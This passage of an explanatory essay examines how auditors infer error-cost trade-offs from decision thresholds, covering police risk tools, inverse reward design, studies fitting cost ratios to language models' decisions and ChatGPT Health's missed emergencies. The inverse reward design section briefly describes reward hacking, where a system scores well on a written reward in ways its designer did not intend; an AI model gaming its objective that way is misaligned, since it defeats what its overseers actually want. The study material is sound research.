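When people can reject a system's recommendation, the threshold determines which recommendation they see but not necessarily the outcome. Oswald and colleagues say that Durham's custody officers kept their discretion, partly because they often had information that HART lacked. The model used only the force's own records, not national databases of convictions and intelligence.

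In autumn 2016, the force asked officers to make their own forecasts without seeing HART's. They agreed with the model in 56 per cent of 888 cases. HART forecast high risk for 15 per cent of the suspects and the officers for 6 per cent. When HART forecast high risk, the officers agreed in only about one case in ten. If they had followed their own forecasts, the force would have avoided many of the false positives it had accepted in order to catch dangerous people, but it would also have missed more of those people.

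These figures measure disagreement rather than overrides, since the officers couldn't see the forecast. The disagreement isn't clear evidence of different values. The force asked officers whether they thought the suspect would be arrested for a serious offence. An officer who answers yes only when an arrest seems more likely than not is using a threshold of 0.5, while HART's designers had deliberately made some errors more common to reduce others. An officer could therefore estimate the same risk as the model and still reach a different classification.

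In a later comparison, HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). Accuracy counts every error equally, so two forecasters can have nearly the same accuracy and make very different kinds of mistakes. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because keeping it up to date and meeting the legal and ethical requirements took too many resources.

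Limited capacity can keep a department from acting on all of a system's forecasts, even when everyone agrees with them. According to Corrections1, Philadelphia planned a high-risk unit of about 50 agents with about 15 cases each, or about 750 places. The murder forecasts flagged about 6 per cent of people, which would have meant more than 3,000 clients for those places. Someone would have had to choose among them or raise the cutoff.

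An auditor can find the trade-off that the system and its users make together by dividing the flagged cases near the threshold into those that people acted on and those they dropped. Suppose that investigators review 100 claims scored 0.20 by the original, calibrated fraud tool. They drop 50, of which 5 are fraudulent, and investigate the other 50, of which 15 are. Dropping the first group makes sense if the cost ratio is at most 45/5 = 9, and investigating the second makes sense if it is at least 35/15, or about 2.3. Both choices are consistent with the manager's ratio of 4. The investigators have used their own knowledge to separate claims that had the same score. If they had instead dropped claims at random because they were busy, 20 per cent of each group would be fraudulent, and the auditor would learn nothing new about the costs from their choices.

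A designer may also choose a lower threshold because they expect people to discard some of the flags. The implied ratio then describes when a case deserves a quick look, which takes much less work than an investigation. Meeting minutes or training materials that explain what staff should do with a flag are the best evidence of which decision the designer had in mind.

These checks depend on records that many organisations don't keep. Oswald (2018) argues from English administrative law, in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, that the reasons for a decision should identify any disagreement between the official and the algorithm and, if the official followed the algorithm, explain why. Under the checklist that Oswald and colleagues propose for police forces, the forces would also justify the percentages of false positives and false negatives, and any precautionary approach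 to false negatives. Such a justification would help an auditor more than the error counts do if it were written before anyone saw the results.

### Written objectives as evidence about what designers want

Even if a written ratio passes through every stage unchanged, its author may have considered only familiar cases. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written objective as an observation about what the designer wants. The paper concerns reward functions, which measure how good each outcome is, as loss functions measure how bad it is. Designers usually write a reward function with certain situations in mind and check that it leads to good behaviour there. The same function can lead to bad behaviour in a new situation, such as a type of terrain that a robot's designer never considered.

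The method assumes that designers tend to choose a written reward if it leads to behaviour they truly want in the training environment. If *r̃* is the written reward and *r*\* is the true one, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r^*\mid \tilde r)\propto P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\,P(r^*).$$

The first term on the right is high when the behaviour that *r̃* produces in training would satisfy someone whose true reward was *r*\*. The second term is how plausible *r*\* was beforehand. The result is a probability for each possible true reward, and often several of them explain the written one equally well.

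Suppose the fraud agency's developers wrote a ratio of 4 after testing the tool on claims where a missed fraud cost about £4,000 and a needless investigation £1,000. The agency may consider any missed fraud four times as bad as a needless investigation, or it may care about the money and consider a missed fraud as bad as the sum lost. Both views lead to a threshold of 0.20 on the test claims, so the written ratio doesn't show which one the agency holds. For a claim on which a missed fraud would cost £40,000, the threshold stays at 0.20 on the first view but falls to 1/41, or about 0.02, on the second. If the developers had also tested the tool on large claims and still written 4, that would have been evidence for the first view.

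Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this uncertainty to make a system cautious in new situations. If the £40,000 claim scored 0.10, investigating it would have an expected cost of £900 on either view. Paying it would have an expected cost of £400 on the first view and £4,000 on the second, so a cautious system would investigate. The researchers' experiments suggested that this approach can reduce the harmful side effects of badly specified rewards. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that the approach reduced "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on the written reward in ways its designer didn't want.

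Later researchers have tried to get more information from designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions that ask the designer to compare possible rewards, and the answers can rule out some of the remaining interpretations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them. The researchers found that this was easier for designers and led to better behaviour. If the fraud agency's developers wrote a ratio of 4 for the smaller claims and 40 for the larger ones, the two figures together would strongly suggest that the agency cares about the money.

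The main lesson for an auditor is to read a recorded ratio alongside the cases and results that its author saw. The Philadelphia officials named a ratio of 10, but they also saw and found promising a set of forecasts that flagged about 6 per cent of people, including 43 per cent of those later charged with murder. Their approval is evidence that they wanted this kind of result in a population where about one person in a hundred would face that charge. It is much weaker evidence that they would want a ratio of 10 for forecasting burglary, or for deciding whom to imprison, where a false positive would do far more harm than giving someone extra services.

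The method still assumes that the designer chose the objective because of the behaviour it produced, which is not true of a developer who wrote 99 to balance the classes and never looked at the resulting decisions. The auditor also has to know which other objectives the designer could have chosen and how the system would have behaved under each, information that *Active Inverse Reward Design* takes as given. Logs of earlier experiments sometimes preserve part of this information. Berk and colleagues, for example, report that varying the ratio between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1 did not change the forecasts enough for anyone involved to express misgivings, so the officials' approval of the forecasts is as consistent with any ratio in that range as with 10 to 1.

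## Inferring cost ratios from language models, which have no set threshold

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can advise someone to go to hospital even though nobody set a threshold or specified a cost ratio, so an observer has neither to look up. Researchers have started to estimate a ratio by asking the model how likely something is, asking it separately what to do, and working out which costs would make its decisions sensible given its probabilities.

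### Fitting costs to probabilities and decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, apply this method to medical diagnosis. They describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer, they give the same description and ask for a diagnosis. They repeat this for many patients and look for the costs that best explain the diagnoses.

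If a model always acted at 0.22 or above and never at 0.18 or below, finding its threshold would be easy. But a language model may act on one patient at 0.15 and not on another at 0.30. The researchers therefore use a logit model, a standard tool in economics, which assumes that a lower expected cost makes an action more likely but not certain. With two options, the chance of acting at a stated probability *p* is

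$$\Pr(\text{act})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[p\,C_{FN}-(1-p)\,C_{FP}\right]}}.$$

The model acts half the time when the two expected costs are equal, which is the usual threshold. Suppose the best-fitting costs are 4 for a false positive and 16 for a false negative. The model then acts half the time at a probability of 0.20, 88 per cent of the time at 0.30 and 12 per cent at 0.10. Costs of 1 and 4 give the same threshold and ratio, but the model would act only 62 per cent of the time at 0.30. Only the ratio of the fitted costs therefore describes the trade-off, while their size measures how consistent the decisions are.

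In the diagnosis tasks, the models could also respond that they were unable to decide. Yamin, Tang and colleagues call this option deferral and give it its own cost, so they estimate the cost of a false negative and the cost of deferral, each as a ratio to the cost of a false positive.

The method assumes that a model bases its decision on the probability it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested how much errors in the stated probabilities would change the fitted ratio. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average changed the typical ratio by at most 2.5 per cent, and averaging five answers instead of using one changed it by less than 2 per cent. These checks cover only random errors. If a model always stated half the odds it acted on, its fitted ratio would be double what it should be, and its decisions could look just as consistent. The same problem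 arises with a manager whose beliefs nobody recorded.

### Fitted costs and the costs a model recommends

The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and two settings of OpenAI's GPT-5, one with a lot of reasoning (working that the model writes out before it answers) and one with very little. The models had to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues also asked each model what the costs of the errors should be, both in general and for particular patients. They then counted how many of its decisions were the best ones under each set of costs, given the probabilities:

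| Model | Costs it recommended in general | Costs it recommended for the patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 99% |

The fitted costs matched 61 to 82 per cent of the ordinary decisions, and the recommended costs matched 24 to 60 per cent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues conclude that the models often can't describe the costs behind their own decisions. But they told the model it was helping to design a decision support system and asked what the relative costs "should be". A doctor might answer that missing heart disease should count for twenty times as much as a false alarm and still behave differently in the clinic. The results therefore show that a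 model's advice about costs is a poor guide to its decisions, but not that it would fail to describe its own behaviour if asked.

The comparison also favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions used in the comparison. But they had only three numbers to adjust, so this advantage probably explains little of the gap between 24 and 82 per cent.

Fitted costs can match nearly all of a model's decisions even when the ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs is uninformative. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that some models deferred on almost every patient in some tasks. A deferral cost near zero reproduces nearly all of those decisions, whatever the two errors cost. On the diabetes task, the fitted costs for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched 98.6 per cent of its decisions, while the costs it recommended matched none. Near-constant deferral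 would produce this pattern, and we would then learn almost nothing about how the model trades a missed case of diabetes against a false alarm.

Adding a probability to the prompt changed the fitted costs. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, so the prompt contained no new information about the patient.

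Learning a patient's true risk should change what a person believes about the patient, but not how bad they think a missed disease is. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested whether the models behaved this way. They predicted how much the true probabilities would improve each model's decisions if its fitted costs stayed the same, and these predictions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. When they also used new costs, fitted to the decisions made with the true probabilities, the correlation was 0.75. This higher correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the new costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results they were meant to predict. The failure of the first predictions is still clear evidence that a ratio fitted under one prompt may not apply under another.

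Fitted costs were more useful for predicting what would happen when the prompt stated the cost of each error. The predicted improvement from replacing a model's fitted costs with the stated ones correlated with the actual improvement (r = 0.56). So the fitted costs describe something real about how these models decide, at least while the rest of the prompt stays the same.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

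The best-known attempt to explain a product's mistakes this way concerns ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026 and said it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with test results and one without, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Physicians had agreed on the correct answers beforehand. D was the only correct answer for 64 of the prompts, and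 the tool chose it for 31 of them (48 per cent).

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this failure came from the tool's implicit priorities. They excluded 384 prompts for which the physicians would have accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health had recommended the emergency department for about 10 per cent of the remaining 512 prompts that weren't emergencies. They interpret this combination of few false alarms and many missed emergencies as a strong preference for saving resources over safety.

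To test whether ChatGPT Health lacked medical ability, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. These included GPT-5-mini, the small OpenAI model that Ramaswamy and colleagues had noted was behind the tool. For a random pair of one emergency and one non-emergency, the models in the main comparison gave the emergency the higher probability 95 to 99 per cent of the time. The other models also made better decisions by default, catching 94 to 100 per cent of emergencies with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 per cent. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against referring too many people explains much of ChatGPT Health's failure, and more of it than limited ability to recognise emergencies does.

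### Telling models how bad each error is

If the problem is an unstated preference, stating one should change the decisions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 configurations (six models at three levels of reasoning) on an expanded set of 1,248 prompts. They told each model how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 (equivalent to thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.01), and asked it to minimise the expected cost. They then fitted a ratio to the decisions and compared it with the stated one.

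| Models | How the fitted ratio responded to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely over most of the range, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek V4 with none | Barely moved, and kept favouring safety |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

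The models in the earlier diagnosis study followed stated costs less reliably. For GPT-5, the fitted ratios moved away from the stated ones in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. The two studies used different tasks as well as different models, so the better results on triage don't necessarily mean that newer models are easier to direct.

These experiments show that most of the models can apply a stated trade-off. They are weaker evidence about why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. A doctor who overlooks the warning signs of severe asthma will also catch more cases when told to refer patients more readily, even if the doctor was never reluctant to refer them.

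### Whether a preference explains the missed emergencies

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health falls below the ROC curve for GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities. A threshold on those probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. A different cost ratio moves a system along its curve, trading more false alarms for more emergencies caught, so it can't explain why ChatGPT Health is below the curve.

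The same difficulty affects the paper's most striking result. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit increased the share of emergencies it referred by roughly 50 per cent, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Catching more emergencies with no more false alarms is good for patients, but it isn't a trade-off. The instruction must have done something other than change how the model weighed the two errors. It may, for example, have made the model examine the cases more carefully.

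The tool's record doesn't clearly show a preference for saving resources either. Its 10 per cent false-alarm rate amounts to about 50 unnecessary referrals, compared with 31 correct ones. Taken together, these referrals were better than sending nobody to the emergency department only if a missed emergency is more than 50/31, or about 1.6, times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The low false-alarm rate hides this because the researchers chose a test with eight times as many non-emergencies as emergencies, so even a low rate produced more unnecessary referrals than correct ones.

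The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that the misses were also concentrated in one disease. The 64 emergency prompts came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. ChatGPT Health missed 28 of the 32 asthma prompts and 5 of the 32 diabetes prompts. It also recommended the emergency department for 35 of the 160 prompts where the correct answer was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A single threshold could produce both results only if the tool assigned most of the asthma patients a lower probability of needing emergency care than the patients in those 35 prompts. That would be a mistake about the patients (or a disagreement with the physicians), and no cost ratio would correct it without sending many more of the less urgent patients to hospital.

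Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four classic emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recognised all 128 prompts. Including them would raise the share of emergencies it caught from 48 to 83 per cent. A general tendency not to refer people might still cause it to miss only the less obvious emergencies, but the diabetes results don't fit this explanation well. The tool missed none of the 16 diabetes prompts that described only symptoms, but it missed 5 of the 16 that added blood tests confirming the diagnosis. Its explanations in those 5 cases mentioned reassuring details, such as normal kidney function or the patient being alert. This suggests that it misjudged the risk, although a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

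The most direct check is to fit a ratio to GPT-5-mini's own probabilities and decisions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues did this for all 18 configurations, including GPT-5-mini, without stating any costs, and every fitted ratio favoured safety, moderately or strongly. This suggests that GPT-5-mini treats a missed emergency as the worse error. The researchers reached the opposite conclusion about the product by comparing its record with the physicians' answers.

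Poor calibration could reconcile the two findings. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated against the physicians' answers. If a model had a threshold of 0.20, but the physicians considered 60 per cent of the patients it rated at 0.20 to be emergencies, its cost ratio would be 4 by its own estimates and about 0.7 by the physicians' answers. The difference would come from the model underestimating the risk, and the right remedy would be better estimates or a threshold that allows for the error.

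The two findings also concern different systems. OpenAI hasn't disclosed ChatGPT Health's instructions, safeguards or exact configuration, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available. GPT-5-mini's decisions resembled the tool's more than the other models' did, which supports the comparison but doesn't make them the same system. ChatGPT Health chose among four levels of urgency, while Yamin, Kelly and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini a yes-or-no question about going to the emergency room now. Any of these differences could have made the product less likely to refer people than the model inside it.

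Asking for the probability that someone "needs emergency care" raises a further problem because, unlike whether a patient will stop breathing tonight, need is not purely a question of fact. Whether a patient with a 10 per cent chance of getting much worse needs to go to hospital depends partly on how one weighs that danger against a wasted night in a waiting room. The model's probability therefore already includes part of the trade-off, as do the labels physicians gave the cases, and the fitted ratio reflects only the rest.

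The evidence therefore gives limited support to the idea that a preference against referral caused the pattern. Misjudged risk in one or two scenarios explains it at least as well, and one of the study's peer reviewers suggested another cause, the distribution of cases in the training data.

### Answering with a letter or in prose

The format of the test may also have affected the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 basic cases to six leading models, not including ChatGPT Health itself. On the four versions of the asthma and diabetes scenarios, the share of answers that fell short of the emergency department depended heavily on the format:

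| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer with a letter | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 35% |
| Patient-style message, answer in prose | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer with a letter | 21% |

Prose answers often told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the symptoms returned. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and converted this advice into a single letter. Whenever they scored an answer below D on these cases, they chose C. Reducing conditional advice to one letter could explain much of the difference between formats, but an observer who fitted a ratio to the letters would conclude that the models gave less weight to missed emergencies when they wrote in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate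 a change in the advice from a change in how they scored it, because each format produced a new answer.

In an earlier experiment, they found the opposite effect. They gave five models an asthma case 25 times in each format. All five recommended emergency care every time when answering in prose. When the models had to choose a letter, the two Claude models still recommended it every time, but GPT-5.2 did so 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. A preference about hospital visits should not depend this much on the answer format.

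A physician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed with the benchmark about the asthma case and did not think the patient clearly had to go to the emergency department. If that physician is right, most of ChatGPT Health's 33 missed emergencies were defensible answers, and we can't infer anything from those answers about a willingness to miss emergencies.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three small open models to find the source of the format effect. They trained simple classifiers to detect from this activity whether a case was an emergency. While the models processed the patient description, the classifiers ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency 95 to 100 per cent of the time, whichever format the answer would take. Just before the answer, this fell to about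 87 per cent in the smallest model, 80 to 84 per cent in a larger version of it, and roughly 50 per cent, no better than chance, in the third. At that point, the internal features that contributed most to the choice of letter were those that responded to the multiple-choice instructions.

The researchers conclude that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer. This explanation competes with the idea that the model holds a fixed preference, and the internal measurements alone aren't enough to tell which is right, because a person who recognises an emergency but decides against a referral also has relevant information that their answer doesn't reflect. The information faded about as much before prose answers as before letter answers, so the fading doesn't explain the difference between formats. In the smallest model, altering the features most closely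 linked to the format changed at most 2 of its 60 answers.

A simpler experiment separates the two explanations better. The researchers kept the four recommendations the same but tried every other assignment of the letters A to D. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 55 to 70 per cent, close to the 72 per cent it achieved in prose. With the original letters, it had often told people to see a doctor in the next few weeks when they needed one within 48 hours. A ratio fitted to those answers would have suggested that the model gave little weight to delays, even though relabelling the options removed much of the problem. Relabelling made little difference to the other two models, which did slightly better with letters than in prose. These models are much smaller than the ones behind commercial products, so the result is a reason for caution about the method but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health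 has the same problem.

### Different descriptions of the same costs

A cost ratio of 4 implies a threshold of 0.20 and corresponds to a bet that wins four points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone maximising their expected points should take the bet whenever the event has at least a 20 per cent chance. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, described the trade-off to models as a cost ratio, a threshold and a bet, and compared the resulting decisions. The tasks were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

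The weaker models had different fitted thresholds for different descriptions of the same problem. They often needed a higher probability to act when the action was a bet. Suppose such a model has a fitted threshold of 0.20 when the prompt states the costs of errors and 0.40 when it offers a bet. Its fitted cost ratio would be 4 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, with no reason to prefer either as the model's real trade-off. Smolin and Wilder note that a reluctance to bet could be ordinary risk aversion, which the formula leaves out. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined this way, mostly did not show these effects, and its thresholds were close to the ones in the instructions.

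Smolin and Wilder's results also support using stated probabilities, at least for capable models. They asked each model 16 questions about every case and tested how well some of the answers predicted the others. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The share was much lower for weak models.

But the probability can change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had written. Since Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, a model may reason its way to 0.15 in one and act on something closer to 0.30 in the other. This may be why no fitted ratio can explain some of the decisions.

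Mentioning the stakes can also change the probability a model gives. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability. They then gave the models the same facts with the costs of each error, and asked for a probability and a decision together. When the models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities moved by about 0.16 to 0.24 on average, beyond what random variation would explain. These shifts were several times larger than the noise Yamin, Tang and colleagues had added in their check. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability in the same answer. For models like these, a cost ratio fitted to probabilities from a separate conversation could be badly wrong.

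Training reduced both problems. The researchers took the probability each model had given before it saw the costs, calculated the best decision for that probability under those costs, and trained the model to give both. The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects, such as from finance to medicine, but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When training left out a class of descriptions, models that answered without reasoning still contradicted their own probabilities in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions on that class. A model can therefore learn to apply costs consistently in familiar wording without having a single ratio that holds for every wording.

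### What a fitted ratio says about the model and its developer

A fitted ratio summarises how a model's decisions relate to its stated probabilities under a particular prompt. It can do this well for a capable model whose decisions are consistent. In the triage experiments, each model's stated probabilities and fitted ratio together generally reproduced 80 to 100 per cent of its decisions. A hospital could use the ratio to compare two models before choosing one, or to find out whether an update had made its chatbot more reluctant to refer people. The hospital should test with the prompts its patients or staff will use, and check the model's probabilities against outcomes.

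We can infer very little about the developer from the same ratio. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found that a single model's default ratio changed with how much it reasoned. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic decided that a missed emergency should matter more at one reasoning setting than at another. The differences are more likely an unmeasured side effect of training.

OpenAI's public statements don't show how it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit either. A company that says its product isn't for diagnosis may have thought carefully about missed emergencies or not at all. According to Pulse, OpenAI responded to the study by saying that the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

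An improvement in a later version would be just as hard to interpret. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in only 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions. The cases differ from the asthma scenario that ChatGPT Health usually got wrong, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even on identical cases, a better result would reflect a change in OpenAI's trade-off only if someone had decided that the model should refer more people. The newer model might instead recognise emergencies more reliably, or OpenAI might have given it different instructions.

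Evidence from inside OpenAI would be better. If the company's instructions to the model or to the people who rated its answers had specified how many unnecessary visits were worth one caught emergency, that would be a written objective like the one in Philadelphia. If staff had known before the launch that the product missed most asthma emergencies and released it anyway, we could infer that they found this acceptable, or at least not bad enough to delay the launch. The fitted ratio would help them find such a problem, but it can't show whether they knew about it.

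When a prompt states the costs, the trade-off is the prompt writer's. For example, a hospital might tell its chatbot to treat a missed emergency as five times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Fitting a ratio to the chatbot's decisions then shows whether the model follows that instruction. If the hospital used one of the Claude models and asked for a ratio of 100 to 1, the fitted ratio would probably be lower, and an observer who saw only the decisions would underestimate how much the hospital cared about missed emergencies.

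The hospital could instead ask the model only for a probability and apply its own threshold. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Because this threshold adjusts for the model's miscalibration, anyone inferring the hospital's cost ratio from it would also need the reviewed cases.

Developers could also train models not to supply their own trade-off. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of their problems and trained the models to name the missing costs instead of making a decision. Before training, models that answered without reasoning identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43 per cent of problems. After training, they did so in at least 85 per cent. Such a model would have no default ratio to estimate, and a hospital that wanted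 a recommendation from it would first have to say how bad each error was.

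## Testing rival explanations and wording the finding

One manager may set a threshold of 0.20 after weighing missed frauds against needless investigations, while another may set the same threshold because of a shortage of investigators. The two will react differently when circumstances change, so an observer who follows the threshold over time can often work out why it was chosen.

### What each origin predicts

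The table shows what should happen to the fraud tool if, after each change, someone retunes its threshold for the same reason it was originally chosen.

| Origin of the threshold | Fraud becomes more common | The agency hires investigators | Scores rise but rank claims as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing of costs | Fraud rate at the threshold returns to its old level | No change | Printed threshold rises until the fraud rate there is back at its old level |
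| Limited capacity | Share of claims flagged stays the same | Share flagged rises | Printed threshold rises until the share flagged is back at its old level |
| Target for frauds caught | Share of frauds caught stays the same | No change | Printed threshold rises until the share caught is back at its old level |
| Highest sum of sensitivity and specificity | Fraud rate at the threshold rises with the overall rate | No change | Printed threshold rises and the same claims are flagged |
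| Default or copied number | Printed threshold stays the same | No change | Printed threshold stays the same and more claims are flagged |

The invented set of 10,000 claims shows how large the differences can be. Suppose the number of frauds triples at every score, but the agency still receives 10,000 claims and the software scores them as before. Before the change, the agency investigated the 1,000 claims that scored 0.20 or higher.

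| Origin | Lowest score investigated | Claims investigated | Frauds caught | Fraud rate at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.20 | 1,000 | 62% | 20% |
| Cost ratio of 4 | 0.10 | 2,843 | 77% | 28% |
| Staff for 1,000 investigations | 0.50 | 1,000 | 43% | 78% |
| Target of catching 60 per cent | 0.20 | 1,776 | 62% | 47% |
| Default of 0.20 | 0.20 | 1,776 | 62% | 47% |

A manager with a cost ratio of 4 now investigates claims scored 0.10, because 28 per cent of them are fraudulent, and still pays claims scored 0.02, where the fraud rate is 7 per cent. With more finely spaced scores, the manager would set the threshold at the score where the fraud rate was exactly 20 per cent. A manager with a fixed staff has to raise the threshold instead.

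The last two rows are identical, so an auditor can't distinguish a target from a default by looking at a rise in fraud, but can do so by looking at a change in the scores. If an update added 0.10 to every score, an agency with a target would raise its threshold to 0.30, while one that had accepted a default would leave it at 0.20 and start investigating claims that used to score 0.10. The same update would not distinguish a target from a weighing of costs or a staffing limit, because the agency would end up investigating the same 1,000 claims in all three cases. An auditor who has seen only a change in calibration can therefore test for a default and little else.

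Adding staff is the cleanest test of a capacity limit, and it sometimes also provides evidence of a cost ratio. If the agency doubles its investigators, lowers the threshold to 0.10 and then leaves some of them without cases, something other than staffing made it stop at 0.10. The new threshold is then much better evidence of a cost ratio than the old one was.

Another test is whether the threshold moves when the stakes change. PoliticsHome reports that Suffolk Police normally set the match threshold for live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, at 0.55 or above. The force says it might go lower just after a terrorist attack because of the continuing threat to the public. That stated reason suggests the force would consider missing a suspect worse than usual, but a lower threshold alone would not show this. Suspects are also more likely to be nearby after an attack,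 so a face that scores 0.50 is more likely to be a true match than on an ordinary day. A force would lower its threshold for that reason even if it had not changed how it weighs missed suspects against false matches.

All of these tests work only if someone has retuned the threshold. If nobody has changed it since launch, it will look like a default whatever its origin, and its later history gives almost no evidence of why anyone chose it.

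### Putting the evidence together

Decisive tests are rare, but Bayes' rule shows how far a weaker test should shift an observer's opinion. Suppose an auditor initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to a cost judgement, 0.4 to a default or a statistical rule, and 0.4 to a capacity limit. The auditor then learns that fraud has become much more common but the agency still flags the same share of claims. This is very likely under a capacity limit, but would be an unlikely coincidence under the other explanations. The starting probabilities and the likelihoods below are invented.

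| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a constant flagged share | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost judgement | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Default or statistical rule | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 17% |
| Capacity limit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 78% |

The updated figures are each product divided by their total, 0.46. An auditor who started out much more inclined towards a cost judgement, giving it 0.6 and each of the others 0.2, would end at about 21, 14 and 64 per cent. This evidence should therefore persuade both auditors that capacity is the most likely explanation.

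A second year with the same flagged share adds very little evidence if the share stayed constant only because nobody reviewed the tool. Multiplying by the same likelihoods again would then put the probability of a capacity limit too high, at 95 per cent.

The explanations also overlap, because a manager can weigh the errors carefully and then have too few investigators to act on the result. If capacity set the threshold, the manager may still have had a view about how serious each error is, but the threshold doesn't show what it was.

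### Records, rejected alternatives and later changes

A document from the time of the choice can outweigh all of this. Suppose the auditor finds minutes in which managers compare missed frauds with needless investigations, and judges such minutes twenty times as likely under a cost judgement as under the other explanations. The probability of a cost judgement then rises from 4 to about 48 per cent. Such records deserve the most weight because nobody wrote them to answer the auditor's question, although people sometimes write minutes to justify what they have already decided.

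The content of the record matters as much as its date. According to Biometric Update, South Wales Police use a face-match threshold of 0.64 and allow a lower one only "with a full rationale", and Essex Police publish several paragraphs explaining theirs. London's Metropolitan Police say that independent testing found their system accurate and balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds they use. That is a good reason for a threshold, but we can't infer a cost ratio from it because it compares groups with each other, not missing a suspect with stopping an innocent person.

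The alternatives that the designer saw and rejected come next, and they limit the ratio if the record includes the errors at each one. Later changes are useful in the same way, provided we know what prompted them.

British police supplied an example of both. Forces search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. Wilding and Boffey describe internal documents about the search system's threshold in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent.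 Forces complained about the loss of "investigative leads" and won a reversal within a month.

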